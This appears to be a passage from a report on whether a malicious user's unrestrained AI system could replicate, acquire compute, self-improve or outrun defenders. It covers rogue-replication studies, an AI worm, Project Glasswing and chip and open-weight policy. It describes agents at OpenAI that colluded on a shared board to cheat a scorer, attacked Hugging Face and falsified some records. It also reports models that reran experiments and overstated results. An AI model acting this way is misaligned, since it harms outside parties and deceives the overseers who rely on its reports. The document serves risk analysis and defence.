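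*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compared RepliBench with another 2025 study, by Pan and colleagues, which reported that models could copy themselves. It rated RepliBench as weak evidence against this ability and the other study as weak evidence for it. Neither study showed a system that kept replicating without human help while it acquired resources, avoided detection and added computers. Bengio and colleagues had likewise judged in February 2026 that the systems of the time could not use all the necessary skills together over a long period in the real world.

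Two experiments from later in 2026 went further. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) reported that models could break into other computers and copy themselves there, including in a chain of copies across machines in different locations. The paper separates the danger of a person deliberately releasing such an agent from the danger of an agent replicating on its own initiative, and says that even people with few resources "may soon" be able to release one.

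The other experiment tested a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes how researchers released the worm from a single machine into an isolated virtual network. It spread across several kinds of machine, using a language model small enough to run on one graphics processor. Break-in attempts often failed, but the copies repeated their attempts until one worked. The worm also had no central machine that a defender could switch off.

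A worm can spread to many more computers if it carries a small model like that one, but small models are less capable. Kimi K3, which needs about 44 gaming graphics cards just to fit in memory, couldn't spread this way through home computers. A system could keep its best model on a few large machines and use small models elsewhere, but defenders who found the large machines could then do it a lot of damage.

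METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has examined a "rogue replication" threat model in which AI agents outside anyone's control earn money, acquire computers and copy themselves across hidden clusters. PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources* reports that METR thought the authorities would probably find it impractical to shut such clusters down. METR nevertheless gave low priority to a test threshold for this danger and concentrated on more general abilities, such as acting autonomously and adapting to new situations. That focus also seems sensible for systems released by malicious users, since a system that can't adapt won't last long, however many copies it starts with.

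### What 1,200 agents did together

ChaosGPT couldn't recruit other AI tools, but in July 2026 hundreds of agents at OpenAI recruited each other. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep each one isolated. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents with those tasks began looking for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in a system they shared, and started to use that system as a message board.

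*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, reconstructs what happened next. Over 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face.

The agents divided up the work without a person organising them. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents passed on parts of their assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to the coordinator. The agents also developed rules for who owned a job and who could stop it. Some ran experiments that might make them fail their own tasks, because the results would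 help the group.

The agents were only trying to get a passing score, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the answer to any of their tasks, but they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained it. Hundreds of capable agents spent days working on how to pass that check, which, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built.

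With this kind of coordination, a malicious user who starts 1,000 copies with one goal may not have to manage them, and the group can achieve things that a single copy can't. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot.

The incident is much weaker evidence that agents could keep themselves going. OpenAI supplied the models and the computers, so these agents never had to pay bills, find machines to run on, or deal with an owner who wanted the computers back. Many runs stopped on 12 July, for reasons the investigators didn't know, and the message board was fairly quiet by the end of the next day. The group lasted five days, so it also never had to keep hundreds of agents working towards one goal for months. Over that much time, a mistaken belief like the one about the scorer could waste much more than a few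 days.

Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also found small-scale falsification by agents in roughly 7% of the activity records they examined. A malicious user who relied on such records could be misled about what the system was doing.

### Money and machines

There is little direct evidence on whether agents can support themselves. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked Claude into giving discounts. Later versions did better, but a shop inside an AI company, with patient customers and free computing, is an easy test.

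Growth depends on whether a copy earns more than it costs to run. Suppose a copy costs $100 a day and earns $103.50. If the system spends all the profit on more copies, their number doubles about every 20 days. If each copy earns only $96.50, the number halves in about the same time. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents that collaborate also need a large enough population before their numbers can take off.

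Even a margin of 3.5% may be hard to keep. If the user has downloaded a public model, anyone else can run the same model at about the same cost. If it can do honest work at a profit, other people will use it for the same work, and prices will fall until most of the profit is gone. Owners of newer models can undercut everyone. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports Epoch AI's upper estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. A system with 10,000 copies would account for about one in every 200,000 of those agents.

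An unrestrained system would face fewer competitors in crime than in legal work. METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication gives the example of agents that capture 5% of the takings from a common type of email fraud against businesses, which would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That would make the agents a formidable criminal gang. If an AI chip costs $2 an hour to rent, though, $200 million would pay for about 11,000 chips for a year, far fewer than the largest developers have.

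The system could also steal computing power directly. *Ecology of AI Agents* cites reports of criminals who used stolen cloud accounts in attacks on AI services, and of others who hijacked graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. Such theft can grow extremely fast at first. In January 2003, the Slammer worm doubled about every 8.5 seconds in its first minute. It infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes, then ran out of new ones to infect. An AI worm could look for new weaknesses, so it might keep spreading for longer, but most of the computers it reached would be too weak to run a good model, and owners would notice if their computers became very slow.

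### AI that does AI research

A system that can't get many more machines could still become more powerful by improving its own software. The best evidence comes from companies that already use AI to build AI.

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on models, computing power and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the figure at 1.9 times, based on benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

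METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the extra speed, and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Outsiders can't properly check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

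Even the high figures are for people working with AI. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers had seen "signs of life". A malicious user with no research team needs the AI to do those parts on its own.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves a finished model to its users.

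These are rapid gains, but research projects consist of many tasks that depend on each other. If a project needed ten tasks and an agent had a 46% chance of completing each, it would complete all ten about once in 2,400 tries. The project can still succeed if a person notices and fixes each failure, but an agent working alone must recognise its own failures.

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether two AI models could each invent a training method that matched the gains from a recent human one they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had no internet access and 3,000 GPU-hours, the equivalent of one AI chip running for 3,000 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and it apparently did so by copying methods it already knew. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, too little to count as an improvement,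 according to Owen's longer report of the same name.

Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then overstated the results in their reports. The transcripts show that they identified the problem and continued anyway. This is a nuisance for a company, whose researchers have to check everything, but it could cripple a system that improves itself unsupervised. The system might replace itself with a version that had only been lucky in a test, build the next version on that one, and mistake these changes for progress throughout.

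Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably had the human method in their training data but still didn't match it. So the difficulty was in carrying out good ideas as well as having them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports similar evidence from two case studies. The agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. Agents are better at problems where they can easily verify success.

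### How much of this needs a large company

The malicious user could afford Epoch AI's experiment, which used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but would struggle to repeat it often enough to make progress. A user with ten AI chips would need 12.5 days for each attempt of that size. A developer with a million chips could make 8,000 attempts a day if it used them for nothing else. The developer could also test whether a method still works on a very large model, which is impossible with ten chips.

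Researchers at large companies also use a great deal of AI to get the speed-ups they report. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives a figure of up to $23,000 a day and reports OpenAI's view that people are still central to developing AI. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), estimated that AI companies have about 10,000 times as much computing power as the public. That was an offhand estimate in a social media post, but only a very large error would make much difference here.

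These figures don't measure how much of the speed-up would remain without the company's machines and staff. Doubling the pace of a person who has never trained a model produces a much smaller gain than doubling the pace of a company with thousands of experts.

The need for staff could disappear. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, reads METR's report as finding no clear bottleneck. He thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI does all the work of building better AI, less than a year away. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI are more cautious, arguing that the debate about an intelligence explosion like this rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them.

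If AI research does become fully automated, a malicious user may eventually be able to download a model that can do it. METR also finds that public models are quickly getting better at this work, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. But by then the leading developers would have had automated researchers for months and would have run them on far more hardware. A six-month lag also matters more when progress is faster, because at twice the old pace it covers as much progress as a year used to.

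### Overtaking the leader

A short calculation shows how fast the user's computing power would have to grow. Let *M* be the leader's computing power and *m* the user's, and let them grow continuously at yearly rates *r* and *g*. After *T* years the leader has *M*e^(*rT*) and the user has *m*e^(*gT*). The two are equal when

*T* = ln(*M*/*m*) / (*g* − *r*).

If *g* is no larger than *r*, the user never catches up.

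Suppose the leader has a million AI chips and triples its computing power every year, while the user has ten chips, one hundred-thousandth as many. Then ln(*M*/*m*) is about 11.51 and *r* is ln 3, or about 1.10. To overtake within one year, the user needs *g* = 11.51 + 1.10 = 12.61, which means doubling about every 20 days. To overtake within three years, *g* must be 11.51/3 + 1.10 = 4.94, which means doubling about every 51 days.

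Waiting helps only to a limited extent, because the leader's computing power keeps growing. It doubles every 230 days, so the user's must double faster than that to catch up, however long the user is willing to wait. With Wildeford's 10,000-fold gap instead of a 100,000-fold one, the user's computing power would have to double about every 25 days to catch up in one year, or about every 61 days to catch up in three, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact size of the gap.

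The early doublings are easier. At one every 20 days, the user would go from ten chips to 1,000 in about 133 days. Renting 1,000 chips at $2 an hour costs $48,000 a day, which a successful criminal operation might pay. By the end of the year, however, the user would need three million chips, at a cost of $144 million a day. Overtaking in three years would take 27 million chips. However much the system earns or steals, the world's factories and power stations have to supply the chips and electricity, and most existing chips already have owners. Assuming a constant growth rate therefore favors the user, as Slammer's short period of growth suggests.

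### If the software improves

Better software can substitute for more hardware. If a program does the same work with a tenth of the computation, ten chips can do the work that previously took a hundred. One can include this in the formula by adding each side's yearly rate of software improvement to its rate of hardware growth.

Improvements that both sides get cancel out, as falling training costs do, so only an advantage that one side keeps to itself changes the result. The table shows how quickly the user's hardware would have to double.

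| Software efficiency | To overtake in one year | To overtake in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Improves equally for both | about 20 days | about 51 days |
| Improves tenfold a year for the user only | about 25 days | about 96 days |
| Improves tenfold a year for the leader only | about 17 days | about 35 days |

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, so a tenfold yearly improvement is not outlandish. But that figure reflects the work of the whole industry, and some of the decline may come from cheaper hardware. For the second row of the table to hold, the user's system would have to make tenfold gains every year on top of the leader's own, and keep them secret. The third row is easier to believe, because leading developers have more researchers and more machines for experiments, and increasingly keep their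 best methods to themselves.

A sudden discovery could do more than steady improvement. If the system found a secret way to make its software 1,000 times more efficient, the gap would shrink from 100,000-fold to 100-fold, and the user could overtake the leader within a year by doubling the hardware every 44 days. To overtake the leader in a year with only the original ten chips, the system would need software 300,000 times as efficient as the leader's. Nobody can rule out such a discovery. People who expect an intelligence explosion think AI research may contain many large gains that humans haven't found, and the formula doesn't exclude this. But the system would be searching with ten chips, and it would have to make the discovery before developers who have similar or better systems and vastly more chips.

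The formula also treats computing power as the only thing that matters. A user who matched the leader's hardware would still have an older model unless the system had improved itself, and would face the other large developers as well as the leader. But efficient software helps even a user who never catches up. A system that can do the same work on a tenth of the machines costs a tenth as much to run and leaves much less to notice.

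## Whether others could stop it in time

An AI ability that could do great harm usually appears first in a closed model, whose developer can watch how customers use it. Later an open-weight model catches up, somebody trains away its refusals, and anyone can use the same ability unmonitored. Other people have their best chance to prepare for an unrestrained system between the ability's first appearance in a closed model and its arrival in an open-weight model without refusals.

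For hacking, the window has recently lasted about four to seven months from the closed model's release. Stealing the weights could cut it to days.

In that time, defenders must notice the ability, find the weaknesses it could exploit, repair them, and get the repairs to everyone at risk. The last step is often the slowest because it depends on millions of people who may never have heard of the model.

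Suppose a new model finds 1,000 serious flaws in its first month, and the people who maintain the software can repair 100 a month. After five months, 500 flaws remain, and an attacker may need only one. The maintainers can improve their chances by repairing the worst flaws first, if they can tell which those are. If the model keeps finding flaws faster than they can repair them, the backlog will grow however much time they have.

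Tse and colleagues think the decision to publish a model should depend partly on the state of society's defences, so the same model could be too dangerous to release one year and acceptable the next. They think the effect on risk depends on whether defences improve and spread faster than open models improve and reach attackers, because publishing a model also helps some defenders, who can adapt it and run it themselves.

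### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to use the window when it finished Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it gave the model to about 50 partners who build or maintain important software, and kept it from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that no company, including Anthropic, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have similar models soon. This was partly confirmed within five months, when GLM-5.3 scored almost the same as Claude Mythos Preview on one test.

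In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find two versions before. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 possible flaws in them that it rated high or critical. People checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them.

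Repairs came much more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies with staff to repair their own code were faster. In three weeks, business customers patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that anyone could buy.

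The gap between flaws reported and flaws fixed was still there in November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. After excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries, Garrity counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the number marked fixed had risen by only 15 since early September, while total findings had risen by almost 12,000.

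These figures make the project look worse than it was. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), from a German technology site, compares them with Anthropic's own dashboard, which counts 629 patched flaws, about one in eight of those reported. The dashboard also includes repairs by maintainers who never answered the report. Neither count includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products. VulnCheck also sells data on software flaws, so it has a reason to seek attention.

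Some reports also don't warrant a repair. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. By 2 November, outside reviewers had checked only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company doesn't have enough people to check the rest. Anthropic has sent thousands of unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, which leaves the checking to people who were already short of time.

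The window probably helped Mozilla and other organisations that could assign staff to the problem, but it was too short for volunteer projects. Even on the more generous count, about seven in eight reported flaws had no patch by November, about two months after GLM-5.3 became publicly available. Many of those reports were recent, though, so that share may fall.

### How many flaws attackers use

Glasswing accounts for a small part of the software flaws that people are finding. By 13 November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded flaws in 2026, against about 48,000 in all of 2025. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers have used stayed near 1.4%, with 1,363 used in 2026. AI-found flaws seem no more dangerous than others. In the first half of the year, VulnCheck knew of attacks using 14 of 1,061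 such flaws, or 1.3%.

If the share of flaws that are attacked stays the same, doubling the total still doubles the number attacked. Other counts show a smaller rise. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Cisco's security researchers found recorded flaws up 105% in a year and additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws up 37%. Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds. The three organisations keep different lists, but all find that attacks have grown, and two find that they have grown more slowly than discoveries.

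Cisco's researchers also expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. If they are right, defenders who survive the next few years will have much sounder software. New code will have new flaws, but developers can use AI to look for them before release.

Attackers have become faster. The median time between a flaw's publication and its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Greig (2026), in *Google*, describes a February case in which an AI agent found a flaw in widely used remote-access software. Google saw one group exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups joined within a week. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a repair, which shows them where the flaw was.

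A published repair therefore starts a second race, between attackers studying it and users who have not yet installed it. An unrestrained system some months behind the frontier can compete in this race, as GLM-5.3 did in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment.

The 1.4% figure is reassuring about today's attackers, who have limited time and need only a few good flaws to exploit. It is weaker evidence about a system with thousands of copies, which could try to exploit many more of the flaws that human criminals ignore.

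### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, defenders had to repair much of the web quickly. About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. Researchers had found several worrying bugs in it in 2024, but these went unfixed because nobody could turn them into an attack. In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) recounts how a team at the security firm Calif, with help from AI, built working attacks from the bugs in 2026 and told the foundation that maintains PHP.

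The foundation released emergency patches for the flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, on 21 October. OpenAI said frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). But the lead was small. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October and says mass activity began soon after the patches came out. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

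Some attacks succeeded. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that hackers linked to China compromised 24 firewalls and broke into a network with ties to the US government. Whittaker nevertheless concluded at the end of the month that people had largely averted a wave of mass website hacks. In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the response had been an overreaction. This is hard to settle because a successful defence and a false alarm can both end with little damage.

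The episode supports the view that better-equipped rivals can protect others, because researchers with strong models found the attacks and gave the maintainers time to respond. But defenders had judged the bugs harmless based on what attackers could do in 2024. Each more capable model can make such judgements wrong, so defenders have to recheck the flaws they decided to leave alone as well as look for new ones.

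### Why biology leaves less room

A software company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to every customer overnight, but vaccinating people takes much longer. A new vaccine has to be designed, tested and manufactured, then injected into billions of people, some of whom will refuse. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine, but the omicron variant later spread much faster than that.

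Searching for weaknesses early is also less useful in biology. Mozilla can patch a hole it finds in Firefox, but if a biologist uses a powerful model to find a dangerous virus that somebody could make, there may be no defense against it, and the biologist has to keep the discovery secret. Defenders can't prepare a separate vaccine for every virus an attacker might choose.

Broader defences, such as Buterin's air filters, take years to install, so the work has to start before the window opens. Governments could also require companies that make custom DNA to check each order for dangerous sequences, which Tse and colleagues list among the ways to strengthen society's defences. Like mail filters against fraud, these checks don't depend on the model refusing harmful requests.

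Attackers are slower in biology too. A stolen password works at once, but growing an organism takes materials, space and skilled people, and the police have a chance to notice each step. Extra time to stop an attack therefore helps more in biology than in computing, and developers can provide it by leaving dangerous biology out of the training data. But if an attacker still releases a contagious disease, defenders have far fewer ways to limit the damage than after a computer attack.

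### Limiting the machines it runs on

To stop a system from growing, which patches and vaccines don't do, governments could limit its supply of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares advanced AI chips with uranium. Countries could restrict who built nuclear weapons by controlling uranium, and they might likewise keep large numbers of chips from terrorists and small hostile states if they know where the chips are.

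They propose monitoring shipments, keeping inventories, reporting suspicious sales to allies, and confirming that obsolete chips go out of use. Manufacturers could also update the basic software on each chip so that it reveals its location. These measures would block growth, the fourth step to dominance. A user trying to overtake the leading developer would eventually need millions of chips. Collecting that many unnoticed would be difficult even now, and tracking would make it harder.

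The main objection to chip controls is that a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. Unlike uranium, chips can be used over the internet, so a person in one country can rent or steal time on chips in another. Data centre operators would also have to check their customers, and honest customers may object to the loss of privacy. Even then, an AI system could spread its work over many stolen accounts. Chip controls also do very little to stop a small attack, which may need only one rented machine.

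The United States has begun to regulate remote use of advanced chips. Since 19 November, these chips have needed a licence if they are in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Chinese developers had been using data centres abroad to access Nvidia chips they couldn't import.

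The rule is about competition with China and is unlikely to cover a criminal who rents a few hundred chips. It could still affect malicious users at the first step, obtaining a system, because Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. That would give defenders more time. But the rule can't affect models that people have already downloaded, and it gives Chinese companies another reason to develop chips that the United States doesn't control.

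Hendrycks and colleagues also propose guarding the weights of the most advanced models more closely and having AI companies detect malicious customers. Better security keeps thieves from getting the weights, but it doesn't help when a developer publishes them. Detection makes it harder to use a closed model for harm, but a user with a private copy avoids it completely.

### The threat of sabotage

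If a rival state seemed close to dominating the world with AI, other states might attack its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this threat already exists and could deter anyone from trying to dominate. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States could secretly sabotage a training run or, at worst, physically destroy the machines. This would block the fifth step, outrunning everyone else.

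They distinguish two kinds of advantage that a state might gain from AI. One would let it subdue opponents without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example by suddenly disabling their power grids. The other, a "strategic monopoly", would also let it escape nuclear retaliation, perhaps by finding every nuclear submarine and mobile missile launcher or by building an effective missile defence. A strategic monopoly is close to what Bostrom means by a decisive strategic advantage.

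Threats work best on people who can be found and want to survive. They may restrain a head of state or the chief executive of an AI company. Hendrycks and colleagues rely instead on chip controls and security against terrorists, who may have little to lose. If a private user did manage to fill a data centre, a government could simply send the police, provided the data centre was in a country willing to help. If the system were spread over thousands of hijacked computers, the police would have no single building to raid, and switching it off by force would damage innocent people's property.

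The main objection to relying on states to stop each other's AI projects is the danger of war. A government can't see exactly how advanced its rival's AI is, especially when progress comes from better software on the same machines. It may start a war over a harmless project if it attacks too early, or fail to stop a dangerous one if it waits for certainty. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on clear steps of escalation, open their data centres to some inspection and build them far from cities. These measures would make mistakes less likely and less deadly, but they require cooperation between governments that are preparing to sabotage each other.

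### Rules on publishing weights

A developer can block the first step for most malicious users by not publishing a dangerous model. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues published a framework for making this decision, which sorts models into three zones. A green model is safe enough to publish even after somebody has removed its refusals or trained it for harm. A yellow model needs restrictions, such as a staged release or access only for approved researchers. A developer should not publish a red model until further work has reduced the risk.

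One proposal is that developers attack their own models before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It also calls for treating an ability as dangerous at a lower level in an open model than in a closed one, because an open model reaches every kind of attacker, from beginners to teams as well equipped as the developer's own.

In one staged release, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks. Maintainers needed that long on average to patch one serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, so the security partners who saw GLM-5.3 first can't have repaired very much. A staged release that ends with the weights on the internet postpones the danger, and the delay helps only if defenders can finish some of their work in that time. The framework is also voluntary, and developers decide which zone their own models belong in.

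*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, compared national approaches and found no common standard for when a developer may publish an advanced model. One company can publish a model after hardly any testing even if another considers it too dangerous to release. Meta, for instance, published its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

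The table sets what they found in July 2025 beside some of the later changes.

| | July 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The AI Act covers open and closed general-purpose models, and a voluntary code helps developers comply | An amendment of July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| United States | Voluntary guidelines, after President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety | The licensing rule of November 2026 covers chips, not the publication of weights |
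| China | Rules from 2023 cover open and closed models but mostly concern content, intellectual property and users' rights | New official guidance in September 2026, and plans for faster legislation |

The European rules are the most specific about open models. If a model poses what the law calls systemic risk, its developer must evaluate it, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and protect it from intruders, even if the weights are public. Somebody who modifies a model enough to change its abilities or risks substantially can become legally responsible for it as a provider. (The postponed duties in the table, which The National Law Review described in July 2026, concern uses such as hiring and medical devices.)

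In China, the national cybersecurity standards committee wants model developers and open-source communities to agree on rules, warn users of risks and state which uses they prohibit. On 3 November the country's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026).

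These rules won't restrain a malicious user, who will ignore both a legal duty to report incidents and a prohibition in a licence. Özcan and colleagues note that people allegedly used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. The rules can only influence developers and the websites that host their models. They also have to cover every country with a capable developer, because a European user can download whatever a company elsewhere has published.

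### What openness protects

There are strong reasons to publish weights. Researchers who study how a model works inside often need the weights, and outsiders can check a developer's claims about an open model without asking permission. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers and keep patients' records in the building. A security team can use one on code that must stay confidential.

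Openness also leaves people less dependent on a few companies and on the governments that can give those companies orders. If only closed models existed, their owners could raise prices, cut off critics or decide which countries got the best defences. Strict limits on publishing, even if designed to stop terrorists, could help a dictator or someone misusing one of these companies by leaving them with fewer capable opponents.

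The value of these benefits is harder to estimate. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to countries' economic output in the long run, but they acknowledge that nobody has comparable evidence for advanced open-weight models. Many of the benefits also don't require the newest model. An interpretability researcher can learn a great deal from a year-old model, though a security team defending a power station may need the latest one.

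The main argument for limits is that publication is permanent. A developer that publishes a model six months too early can't correct the mistake, while waiting too long only delays some useful work. Özcan and colleagues therefore want openness to depend on evidence of safety, with more freedom for less capable models and restricted access in doubtful cases.

If the developer waits, though, its competitors may publish first and take its users. It would also have to wait a long time for the weakest defenders to catch up. After seven months of Project Glasswing, most of the volunteer projects that Anthropic had contacted still hadn't caught up. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts think giving more people the tools to find flaws won't remove the shortage of people to fix them. Funding people to fix flaws would make each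 month of delay more useful, and it wouldn't require settling the argument about openness first.
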